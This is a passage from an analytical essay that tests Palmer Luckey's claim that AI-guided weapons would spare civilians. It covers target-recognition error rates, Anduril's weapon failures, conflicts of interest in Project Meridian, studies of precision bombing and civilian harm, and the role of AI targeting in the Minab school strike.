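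Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training data. It averaged 57 percent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. When the training data included images at the new angle for thirty vehicle models but not for the other ten, the software correctly identified the ten only 9 percent of the time at a 45-degree gap. It mistook them for one of the thirty almost 90 percent of the time. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, although the experiment did not measure confidence scores.

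The percentages are a poor guide to how often a mine would fire at a bus, because they come from aerial images and because confusing two models of van is a much smaller mistake than confusing a van with a tank. Their apparent cause is more worrying. A mine whose training images all showed tanks in open fields and buses in towns might do well in its maker's tests but badly when a bus crosses a field.

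Engineers can recover part of the loss by adapting detectors to new areas. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, reports that this improved detectors' scores by 4 to 23 percent over ordinary training. But somebody first has to know where the weapon will be used and collect images from there.

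Ukraine has more labeled battlefield footage than most countries. Its Ministry of Defence says in *Smart weapons* that its training platform holds 5 million labeled frames, and that the resulting software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in the army's video streams. The ministry gives no false alarm rate, but it says a human operator makes the final decision on each target, which makes false alarms less dangerous than they would be in a mine.

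### Conditions inside a mine

A mine would have to run such software on very little power. A small computer that drew 10 watts continuously would use about 7 kilowatt-hours in a month, more than 100 laptop batteries hold. Waking the computer only when something approaches would save most of that energy but leave less time to identify the object. Power is less of a constraint for a drone, because its battery only needs to last for one flight.

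When little power is available, the model usually has to be small, and small models make more mistakes. In van Woerden and colleagues' test, the smallest of the newest models got 70.5 percent of the clear photographs right, compared with 88.5 percent for a version about 20 times its size. Simulated rain widened the gap. Averaged over every amount of rain from none to total cover, accuracy works out to about 31 percent for the small model and about 61 percent for the large one.

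Rain and snow lowered accuracy more than solid obstacles did, because they break up an object's whole outline instead of hiding one part of it. A mid-sized model lost 22 percentage points when vertical bars covered about 80 percent of the image, and 60 points when rain covered the same share. A quick round of extra training on military vehicles raised one model's accuracy on clear images from 55.6 to 88 percent, but its average accuracy across all amounts of snow rose only from about 30 to about 32 percent.

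Grass, parked cars and dips in the road can also hide a vehicle from a sensor on the ground until it is close, and it may then be gone in seconds. The Ukrainian system takes 2.2 seconds to detect one piece of equipment, and a bus at 50 kilometers an hour covers about 30 meters in that time. The short distance also helps, though, because a nearby vehicle fills more of the image, and the detectors in the study by Liezenga and colleagues found large objects most easily.

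Target recognition could also get worse the longer a mine stays in place. Dust settles on the lens, plants grow in front of it, and nobody can safely walk up to an armed mine to clean it. The software becomes outdated as the enemy changes its vehicles and habits and finds ways to fool it. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that target recognition in Ukraine now works at 1 kilometer on average in combat, up from 300 meters. It adds that the software needs continuous updates with real-world data because opponents get better at evading it. A mine without a data link could not receive those updates.

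A cautious designer could program the mine not to detonate when the data are poor. This would protect buses in bad weather, but it would also let tanks through, so an enemy could wait for rain before sending them across.

### Luckey's destroyer

Luckey gave his own example of reliable recognition on 7 May 2026, in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), a research center at Stanford University. The host, Peter Robinson, had read out a warning from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes meet. Luckey replied that Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots, and that the AI in a weapon is very different. He said a destroyer's heat, outline, electronic emissions and wake make it impossible to mistake for anything else, and that he would bet his life "on every single detection" that it was not a fishing boat.

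He is probably right about this pair of ships. A modern Chinese destroyer is more than 150 meters long, several times the length of most fishing boats, and no trees or houses surround it. The four signals also depend on different physical effects. If each misled the software one time in a hundred, independently of the others, all four would mislead it at once only one time in 100 million. Real errors are less independent, since a storm can spoil several signals at once. A destroyer can also switch off its radar, and a ship at anchor leaves no wake. But then the likely error is to miss the destroyer, which doesn't endanger the fishermen.

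Luckey's bet also concerns the right kind of error, false alarms. He wagers that whatever the software calls a destroyer is not a fishing boat. But he gives no test results, and he told the audience to take what he says "with a pound of salt" because he makes billions from weapons.

In the same answer, he said that engineers can build software that responds exactly the same way every time. This makes a weapon more predictable, which addresses part of Kissinger's worry, but it doesn't make the weapon accurate. Software that mistakes a certain bus for an armored vehicle would do so every time it received the same data.

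The bus and the Russian armor in Luckey's land mine remark are also fairly easy to tell apart. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, drones can recognize armored vehicles and howitzers well because these look so different from anything else the drones are likely to detect. The trade publication adds that computer vision can become unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain.

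Some vehicles are harder to tell apart than a school bus and a tank. An army truck and a delivery truck may be the same model in different paint, which acoustic sensors and radar can't detect. Farmers and soldiers both use pickups, and the thermal detector did worst on pickups at an unfamiliar distance. When a civilian truck drives right beside a military one, their engine sounds mix, and one truck can block a camera's view of the other. Even if the weapon identified both trucks correctly, the civilian driver would be within range of the explosion and might not survive. A weapon limited to tanks would avoid some of these confusions by ignoring trucks, but armies also want to stop the trucks that bring fuel and ammunition.

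### What the object is and what it is used for

Some cases would remain hard even with perfect recognition. A school bus full of children looks the same from outside as one full of soldiers. A system could correctly identify both as buses, but only the one carrying soldiers would normally be a military target. The difference is how people are using the bus at that moment, which its outline, heat and engine noise may not reveal. Similarly, a system could correctly identify a tank without detecting that its crew is surrendering and should not be attacked.

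Telling military vehicles from civilian ones is already a problem in Ukraine. According to Calibre Defence, both armies depend on civilian vehicles for much of their transport to and from the front, and a drone could hardly identify these as military unless it had seen uniformed soldiers get in. A human observer may not know either, but can keep watching, ask another unit or wait, while a mine has to classify the vehicle from a few seconds of data.

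Luckey touched on this when he discussed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to limit military uses of its model. He asked on SpyCast "who gets to define target" and who decides which people are innocent or civilian. He argued that elected leaders should decide this, not companies. His land mine remark is also limited here, because people have to supply the definition of a target that software applies, and a mine would keep applying it after the situation on the road had changed.

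In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets without human help. Less than a year later, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded that one Russian drone, the V2U, probably selects its own targets, and that Russia has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Pilots still flew most drones in the war in Ukraine as of June 2026, according to *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026).

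On 6 July 2026, a different Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The account comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the drone ran on a small Nvidia computer of a kind available through resale markets.

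The drone's software had reportedly been trained to recognize propane tanks. Gas stations often have such tanks, so the software may have classified the object correctly. If so, the deaths did not result from the kind of mistaken identity in Luckey's remark, and more accurate recognition would have made such an attack more likely to succeed.

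## How well have Anduril's own weapons worked?

Anduril's weapons have a mixed record. Several of its drones have crashed in tests, and Russian jamming made others nearly useless in Ukraine, but the company also reports successful strikes there and has won large new orders. Very little of this evidence shows whether the weapons can distinguish military targets from civilian ones, which is what Luckey's remark is about. Anduril does not appear to have published how often its weapons misidentify targets.

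### What the weapons do by themselves

Anduril's products differ in how much they do without a person. According to *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (Rumage, 2026), Lattice, the software that merges their data, mostly helps people make decisions faster, but in some cases it acts autonomously under human supervision.

The Sentry, Anduril's first product, is a surveillance tower that detects, classifies and tracks people, vehicles and aircraft. Roadrunner is a jet-powered interceptor that identifies, chases and destroys other drones. Its usual targets are unmanned, so the main danger is that it attacks a manned aircraft by mistake. Fury is a fighter jet without a cockpit that flies semi-autonomously beside piloted aircraft.

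Of Anduril's weapons, the Altius is the closest to the one in Luckey's argument. Anduril acquired this family of drones in 2021 when it bought their maker, Area-I. Some models are loitering munitions, which can circle over an area before attacking. The attack version, the Altius-600M, searches for and engages targets autonomously, according to *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. That would make it a fully autonomous weapon. But an AI wrote the entry, which doesn't specify whether a person approves the target first.

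Anduril's public statements about human approval are vague. In a 2018 article for The Washington Post, which Rumage quotes, the founders agreed that nobody should leave the decision to take a human life to a machine without "human direction". An officer who sends a drone to attack any tank in a valley has directed it, even if no person sees the tank before the strike. The founders also wrote that the United States must hold "the technological high ground" before it can "assert a moral high ground", so Luckey was connecting morality with better weapons years before he mentioned land mines.

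On *60 Minutes*, Luckey said he would like "one guy controlling 100 aircraft", which would put fewer pilots at risk. If each aircraft found one possible target an hour, the operator would have 36 seconds for each decision, with no breaks. The operator could approve every attack on a quiet day, but not in the large battles Luckey expects.

Published accounts of Anduril's products contain no evidence that the company makes or has proposed a land mine, and Rumage's list from April 2026 includes none. But Luckey told the Hoover Institution that Anduril has a second showroom, open only to governments, so the public list is incomplete. As far as outsiders can tell, Luckey was comparing another industry's product with his own, not promising a better mine.

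### Crashes, jamming and hits

On 27 November 2025, the Wall Street Journal published an account of Anduril's failures, *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’*. Reuters published another the next day, *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The table sorts the main incidents by what went wrong, based on the Reuters article and TechCrunch's summary of the Journal's findings, *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*.

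| Weapon and place | Date | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost, Ukraine | From 2022 | Jamming and terrain upset flight plans | Navigation |
| Altius, Ukraine | Up to 2024 | Drones crashed and failed to hit targets | Flight and communication |
| Ghost X, Germany | January 2025 | A drone spun out of control near soldiers | Flight (rotor) |
| Drone boats, California | May 2025 | More than a dozen failed in a Navy exercise | Software |
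| Fury, ground test | Summer 2025 | A mechanical fault damaged the engine | Machinery |
| Anvil, Oregon | August 2025 | A test of this counter-drone system started a 22-acre fire | Flight |
| Altius, Florida | November 2025 | Two drones crashed, one from 8,000 feet | Flight |

None of these incidents is a known case of mistaken identity. A drone crash may injure somebody, but it doesn't show whether the drone's software would confuse a bus with a tank.

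The drone boat failures are harder to classify because the fault was in software. The boats stopped automatically after failing to follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, and sailors warned that people could die. Stopping is usually the right response to such a failure, but a boat that stops in a crowded exercise is a hazard. The reports do not suggest that the boats mistook one vessel for another.

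The failures in Ukraine matter more, since they happened in combat. Anduril sent about 40 early Ghosts, which are small reconnaissance helicopters, and in 2023 it sent about 100 Altius drones. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt the Ghosts' flight plans. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, gave up on the Altius in 2024. razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* attributes this to Russian jamming, which often cut communications and left the drones unable to strike.

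The Altius's problems support Luckey's warning at TED that an enemy can break a weapon's radio link. They also suggest that the drones Anduril sent could not complete their missions without that link, although the company was already presenting autonomy as its strength. These problems occurred two years ago, and the current model may do better.

In reply to reports of failed tests, Anduril wrote, "We do fail … a lot." Chomsky quotes the reply at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that the press had picked out a few bad days. It described several repairs, including one after an Altius trial in which a software problem made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The drone flew successfully two days later. According to Semafor, Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf,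 blamed established defense contractors for the criticism. Semafor's columnist thought a company whose worst problem was failed tests was doing very well.

This is a fair defense of the tests, since a company that never crashed a prototype would probably be testing too gently. It is a weaker defense of what happened in Ukraine, where soldiers needed weapons that already worked. Anduril answered that jamming there had cut many drones' effective hit rates to between 10 and 15 percent, and that it used what it learned to redesign the Ghost. Shannon Prior, its spokesperson, told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but didn't give the results. Reuters could not find out how many flights had failed, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

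Successes have also been reported, mostly by Anduril or its customers. Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". Ukraine's military declined to tell Reuters how well Anduril's equipment had performed, citing secrecy laws. Britain's defense ministry, which had bought a further batch of Altius drones for Ukraine's navy for £30 million, said the navy was satisfied with them. Fury made its first flight in October 2025, a few months after the engine damage.

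The US Army has used the newer Ghost X widely. Anduril says that 13 units flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year, and that one brigade with the drone performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents in an exercise than units without it. The exercise is more relevant to target recognition than the flight hours are, because it involved finding the opposing force. But Chomsky's account leaves out how effectiveness was measured and how often the drone's users mistook something harmless for the enemy.

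In the newest result, from Taiwan, the Altius-600M hit every maritime target in live-fire tests, according to the OECD entry, dated September 2026. The entry also links the weapon to Chinese sanctions against Anduril and Luckey. If this result is right, the drone has improved greatly since the SBU abandoned it, although a test range is easier than a battlefield full of jammers.

A hit rate measures how often a weapon strikes what it attacks, so a drone with a perfect hit rate could still attack the wrong boat. To measure false alarms, testers would have to send the drone past harmless vessels, such as fishing boats and ferries, and count how often it attacked one. The OECD entry doesn't mention any harmless vessels in the test.

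### Asaro's question about error rates

Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School in New York and a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, asked in CNN Business' *Palmer Luckey's second act*, "What are the error rates for misidentifying things?" He said nobody really knows without being able to test the system. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reproduces the passage without a date, but it is from late 2018 at the earliest, when CNN adopted the name CNN Business.

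None of the 2025 reports on Anduril's failures includes an answer, and neither does the company's reply as Chomsky presents it. Anduril probably has relevant data, because its Sentry towers have been classifying people and vehicles for years. Even those figures would not be enough to judge a weapon, because a tower's mistakes are less serious. If a tower mistakes a cow for a person, somebody can look again, and the error leads only to a wasted trip.

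Anduril has a reasonable motive for some secrecy, because an enemy who knew which vehicles the software confuses could disguise its own to match. Government testers could still check the error rate in private, but the Pentagon has sharply reduced its central efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

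In its reply, Anduril also defended fielding weapons early and improving them later by citing the view that "an 85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. That can be sensible for range, battery life or resistance to cold, but it would be a terrible standard for recognizing targets. On the road with 1,000 civilian vehicles for every tank, a mine that correctly classified 85 percent of tanks and 85 percent of civilian vehicles would have a 99.4 percent chance of using its one shot on a civilian vehicle.

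### What Anduril has to gain

Luckey makes money when governments prefer AI weapons to older ones. Rumage reported in April 2026 that the US Army had recently merged 120 purchases from Anduril into one ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. If the Army spent the full amount evenly over the ten years, Anduril would receive $2 billion a year, nearly half of the roughly $4.3 billion in revenue it expects for 2026.

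Anduril also expects to lose about $1 billion this year and to make no profit before 2030. Luckey told the Hoover Institution that this is a choice. He said Anduril's most mature products earn a margin of about 40 percent, and that he puts that money into developing new ones.

Garfinkle's figure of $31 billion for Anduril's value is close to the one investors used in June 2025. In May 2026, Luckey's interviewer at the Hoover Institution put the value at about $60 billion, and Luckey did not correct him. The company was raising another $4 billion that spring, which may account for the difference. At $60 billion, investors would be paying about 14 times its expected 2026 revenue, a price that makes sense only if sales keep growing fast for years.

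Luckey argues that Anduril's business model gives it better incentives than its rivals have. Traditional contractors are often paid their costs plus a fee, so they can earn more from delays and expensive parts. Anduril pays for development itself and then sells the finished product, so it loses money if nobody wants the weapon. It spent $900 million of its own money on Fury and the factory for it.

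This rewards Anduril for satisfying the army that buys its weapons, not for protecting the children on the bus. If the army asks for range, price and a high hit rate, the company has little financial reason to spend more on avoiding false alarms. It does have a reason to persuade the public that AI weapons are the humane choice. In the Hoover interview, Luckey told the audience to take his words "with a pound of salt" because he makes billions from weapons. That much caution seems right, since he has published no error rates.

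### Project Meridian

Luckey is also advising the Pentagon on which weapons it will need. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare that Luckey leads with Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. Stanciuc (2026), in *Project Meridian*, reports that Hegseth's memo lists AI, autonomy and robotics among the fields that will change war. In it, Hegseth asks the group to identify the weapons that troops will need and to propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. He also announced a new command for autonomous warfare when he announced the project.

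The objection is that two of the three leaders could profit from the answers. Demarest (2026), in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*, notes that SpaceX and Anduril both have big Pentagon contracts. Begeek's *Elon Musk et Palmer Luckey au cœur du futur militaire américain* (2026) raises the possibility of a conflict between public and commercial interests. The columnist Waldman (2026), in *“Project Meridian” is the stuff of satire*, treats the appointment as a joke.

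Luckey's recommendations resemble what Anduril sells. Shortly before the announcement, he said in an interview that American forces need unified command and control, with every sensor able to support every weapon (Terrill, 2026, *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*). Anduril sells Lattice for that purpose. He also called for missiles that car factories could build, and Anduril designed its Barracuda cruise missiles for mass production with ten tools or fewer. The study covers warfare from deep underground to the space between Earth and the Moon. Luckey listed subterranean warfare among Anduril's lines of business in May, and in 2026 the company bought a firm that tracks objects in space.

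Luckey may simply have built a company around what he believes, but an honest person can still have a conflict of interest. He understands this problem well. He told the Hoover Institution that private companies should not develop defenses against biological weapons without government supervision, because a company could profit from the threat and "someone is gonna follow the incentive".

Hegseth answered the objection only indirectly at the announcement. He presented the country's innovators and technologists as an advantage that its adversaries lack, and said the project was "not about developing new strategies or new policies" but about the "capabilities we must master". That limit does little to answer the objection, because a list of capabilities is closer to a list of things to buy than a strategy would be, and so matters more to a company that sells weapons. Demarest's report on the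 announcement mentions no rule that would keep Luckey or Musk out of discussions about their own products.

By November, the MITRE Corporation, an outside nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, was running the study, Luckey said at the New York Times' DealBook Summit (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says nobody in the West actually wants Ukraine to win*). MITRE sells no weapons, so it could give the study some independence if its staff, rather than the three leaders, decide what the report recommends. Luckey also said the group was looking as far ahead as 2050 and had met the day before at Cheyenne Mountain, a military complex in Colorado.

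At the same event he said that he doesn't decide who America sells weapons to, and called himself "a dog on a chain" who needs to stay that way. That is harder to reconcile with leading a study of what America should buy. The findings are due by 28 January 2027, in a public report with a classified annex. If the recommendations about particular weapons are in the annex, outsiders will not be able to check how many of those weapons Anduril makes.

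## Do more precise weapons spare civilians in practice?

Precise weapons kill fewer people with stray shots. It is much less certain that they reduce civilian deaths over a whole war, because armies may use them more often and a guided missile will hit a school that somebody has listed as a military site. American missiles appear to have hit a school in Iran for this reason in February 2026. The available studies suggest that the rules for choosing targets matter at least as much as the accuracy of the weapon.

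Luckey said on *Fox News Sunday* that people who kill in war should use the best technology available. This rule holds only if better technology leads to fewer civilian deaths in practice, so greater accuracy alone is not enough to support it.

### Misses, wrong objects and mistaken orders

Civilians can die because a weapon misses its target, hits the wrong object, or hits the intended target when the order to strike it was a mistake. Onboard target recognition would help with some of these errors much more than others.

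| Cause | Example | What recognition in the weapon could do |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon misses | A bomb aimed at a depot lands on the houses beside it | Correct some errors of aim in the last seconds |
| The weapon hits the wrong object | A bus sets off a mine meant for tanks | Prevent it, if the sensors can tell the two apart |
| The order is mistaken | A missile hits a school listed as a naval base | Very little, unless the sensors can detect the mistake |

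Recognition software helps most when a weapon would otherwise hit the wrong object, such as the bus in Luckey's land mine example. A mistaken order is harder to catch, because a school and a barracks can have the same walls and roof. If the order describes a building at certain coordinates and the building there matches, the software has no mismatch to detect.

Civilians also die when a weapon correctly hits a military target beside them. According to The Conversation's *Modern warfare*, the Hellfire, a guided missile that drones often carry, has a blast radius of several meters, and even light cloud can disrupt the laser that guides it. Some commanders attack civilians on purpose, and a more accurate weapon makes such an attack more effective.

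### The case for precision

If one unguided bomb in 40 hits its target, an air force will drop 40 bombs on average to destroy one building in a town, and 39 of them will land somewhere else. If four guided bombs in five hit, it will drop an average of one stray bomb for every four buildings it destroys. Bombs that hit with probability p produce an average of (1 − p)/p stray bombs per hit. These hit rates are made up, but the reduction in stray bombs is large whenever accuracy starts low.

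Accuracy also allows smaller explosions, because a crew that expects to miss by two meters doesn't need as large a bomb as one that expects to miss by 100. The Conversation notes that recent Hellfire missiles carry less explosive than earlier ones, to reduce civilian deaths.

The best argument that precise weapons spare civilians comes from the history of bombing. Meilinger (2015), in *Sanctuary from Above*, writes that British and American air leaders entered the Second World War rejecting attacks on cities in favor of precision bombing of industry. Both air forces went on to burn whole cities, partly because their bombers could not reliably hit anything smaller. Meilinger credits guided weapons with greatly reducing the civilian deaths that airpower causes, and calls airpower probably "the most discriminate weapon that exists".

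This supports Luckey on an important point, because a commander who wants to spare civilians needs a weapon that can do it, and an ordinary pressure mine can't. But the argument depends on the commander wanting to spare civilians and knowing where they are.

### Comparing campaigns

A fair test would compare guided and unguided weapons used on similar targets, in similar places, by forces that tried equally hard to avoid harming civilians. Researchers have had to rely on weaker comparisons, because air forces choose weapons to suit the target and its surroundings.

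*Death in the City* (2018), by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, modeled urban bombing in Iraq and Syria. It covered the US-led coalition's campaign against the Islamic State and the Assad government's campaign in Syria, which included heavy Russian bombing. The two campaigns differed in how far they relied on precision or "dumb" munitions, but in both, population density and the intensity of the bombardment were key determinants of civilian harm.

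Assad's forces reportedly targeted civilians on purpose, so the campaigns differed in intent as well as equipment, and the comparison can't show how much difference accuracy made. But it does suggest that campaigns with guided weapons still follow the usual pattern, in which more bombs on a crowded city kill more people.

The label "unguided" is a rough measure of accuracy. *Amid outcry over civilian casualties in Gaza* (Seyler, 2023) reports a US intelligence assessment that 40 to 45 percent of the air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided. Experts told ABC News that pilots can drop such bombs more accurately by diving toward the target. A study that sorted strikes only by type of bomb would understate the benefit of accuracy, because some of the unguided bombs would have been fairly precise.

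Drones are newer and apparently more precise than piloted aircraft, but they have sometimes caused more civilian casualties. Truthdig's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft* describes a US military study of a year of fighting in Afghanistan, in which drone strikes caused ten times as many civilian casualties as attacks by manned aircraft. In a speech that May, President Barack Obama had called conventional airpower "far less precise than drones". Both kinds of aircraft carried guided weapons, so a difference in guidance is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in missions or crew training may have contributed.

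The air war in Yemen is a better comparison, because the same air forces also fought elsewhere. In *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, Bales and Mutschler examine the more than 25,000 air raids that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched there between 2015 and 2022. Over a third hit civilian sites, such as farms, markets, fishing boats and hospitals. Analysts could not identify the target in another 39 percent of raids, so civilian sites made up more than half of the identified targets.

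Saudi and Emirati aircraft also took part in the campaign against the Islamic State in Syria, using American intelligence and operating under American targeting rules and control. Bales and Mutschler write that these strikes focused more narrowly on military targets. They conclude that restraint comes from political systems rather than precision, because democratic governments have to answer to voters, courts and the press.

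The contrast is good evidence that targeting rules matter. It is weaker evidence about democracy, since the two wars had different enemies and aims, and the Saudi government had more at stake on its own border than in Syria. Bales and Mutschler also have to explain Gaza, where a democracy used precision weapons and caused immense civilian harm. They suggest that weaker checks on Israel's government may have made the military less restrained, but acknowledge that Hamas's use of dense urban areas and the trauma of the October 2023 attack also mattered.

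The most careful study, *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), compares American drone strikes in Pakistan before and after a change in the rules. It uses records from 2002 to 2019 that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism compiled from news reports and official statements. Under President George W. Bush, strikes required "reasonable certainty", which allowed some civilian deaths. President Obama replaced this with "near certainty" that the target was correctly identified and that no civilian would die. Officials also had to show that the target was a continuing imminent threat to Americans and that capture was not feasible.

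Obama announced the policy in May 2013, but Raman and colleagues dated its start to 18 to 30 months earlier, based on interviews with officials. They used a regression discontinuity design, in which researchers look for a sudden jump in the data at a cutoff and attribute it to the policy if nothing else changed at that moment. They found that civilian deaths fell by 12 a month, or two casualties per strike, and estimated that the policy prevented 320 civilian casualties.

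American drone strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010, so the monthly death toll would have fallen somewhat even under the old rule. The figure per strike avoids that problem, but the period also includes the killing of Osama bin Laden in May 2011, which badly damaged relations with Pakistan and may have made officials more selective. Many of the casualty reports also came from places that journalists could hardly visit.

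If Raman and colleagues are right, though, the same kind of weapon became much safer for civilians when its users had to meet a stricter standard. That standard addressed mistaken identity and mistaken orders, two problems that accurate missiles had not fixed.

### More strikes, and nearer to civilians

Total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average civilian deaths per strike, so a weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike can still kill more in total if militaries carry out more strikes with it.

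As a made-up example, suppose 100 unguided strikes kill 100 civilians, 80 because bombs miss and 20 because the target was wrong. Guidance prevents nine in ten of the deaths from misses and none of the others, so 100 guided strikes kill 28. If this reassures the army and it strikes four times as often, it kills 112. Of those, 80 die because the target was wrong, which better guidance doesn't prevent.

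Drones may have created what Raman and colleagues describe as a moral hazard, in which people take more risks when others bear the consequences. Drones spared American soldiers from danger, and the Obama administration authorized strikes outside declared war zones at ten times the rate of its predecessor, or one every 5.4 days. With ten times as many strikes, deaths per strike have to fall by 90 percent to keep the total from growing. Obama thought that drones probably did less collateral damage, but later said that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy".

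Conetta (2017) similarly notes that counterterrorism, once the work of special operations units, now relies heavily on guided bombs. He lists mistaken "precision strikes" on mosques, hospitals, refugee camps and wedding parties, including some in city centers and crowded towns. This fits the suspicion that commanders will approve an accurate weapon in places where they would refuse a cruder one, although Conetta himself blames hubris, complex environments and the fog of war.

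Bales and Mutschler argue that the Saudi and Emirati air forces bombed wells, farms and bridges in Yemen partly because precision weapons made such attacks worth the cost. In their view, the air forces would have considered it a waste to carpet-bomb most of these targets.

There is also substantial evidence that more accurate weapons don't have to mean more deaths. Bush had few armed drones for most of his presidency, so some of the increase under Obama would have happened even if nobody had thought drones safer. A drone strike can also replace a ground raid or a heavier bombardment without adding to the violence. The air forces of the Second World War bombed on an enormous scale without any reputation for sparing civilians. And in Pakistan, civilian deaths fell both per strike and per month after the rule became stricter.

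AI could increase the number of strikes by speeding up the search for targets. American forces hit 5,500 targets in the first 12 days of the war with Iran, or about 460 a day. Nobody knows how many they would have hit without AI, since planners had been compiling lists of Iranian targets for decades.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Air strikes had begun earlier that morning, and parents were hurrying to take their children home. One father, Abdollah Karyanipak, was waiting at the front door when the first blast threw him back through the air. He lost two sons, aged 7 and 8. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, notes that he spoke in the presence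 of a local media organization with government ties. The Post verified a video, filmed near the entrance, that shows at least four plumes of smoke.

The death toll is still uncertain. Iranian authorities said that 168 people died. According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced on 3 March that the dead included at least 110 schoolchildren, but it listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. Some news reports put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, probably by mistaking the total number of deaths for the number of children. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

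The school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to the Post's analysis of satellite images, a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, it had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Evidence that outdated intelligence was at least partly to blame was already emerging a week after the strike, according to sources cited in Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a reprint of a CNN story from July. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds, citing the Los Angeles Times, that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school.

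The missiles seem to have hit what they were aimed at. NPR's review of satellite images suggested a precision strike on the whole complex, including the school (Michigan Public, *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported*, 2026). In September, the UN mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack next door, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story reprinted by Gulf News.

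The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), it called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and judged that the United States had acted recklessly. The mission meant that American forces had aimed at the building without properly checking what it was, not that they had knowingly attacked a school. Human Rights Watch had already argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN findings.

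The Pentagon's own first reviews, finished within a week, indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, it had not ordered the standard third stage, a fuller study of the intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the failures went back years. In April, investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

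#### What AI did

American planners used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. The Post reported that Maven also suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and that Anthropic's language model Claude powered part of the system.

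In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and missed or failed to record public information about the school, according to former officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base had probably been on a target list for years. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings.

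A later Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account, which relies on people involved in the internal review. According to that account, military records still labeled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

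These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and software then passed the mistake on to officers who trusted it too much. But the second part relies on anonymous sources. It is also unclear whether Maven's recommendation changed the outcome. A former senior defense official told the Post that they would be surprised if the site wasn't already on a target list, in which case American forces might have attacked it without Maven. No published account shows that Claude processed any information about the school.

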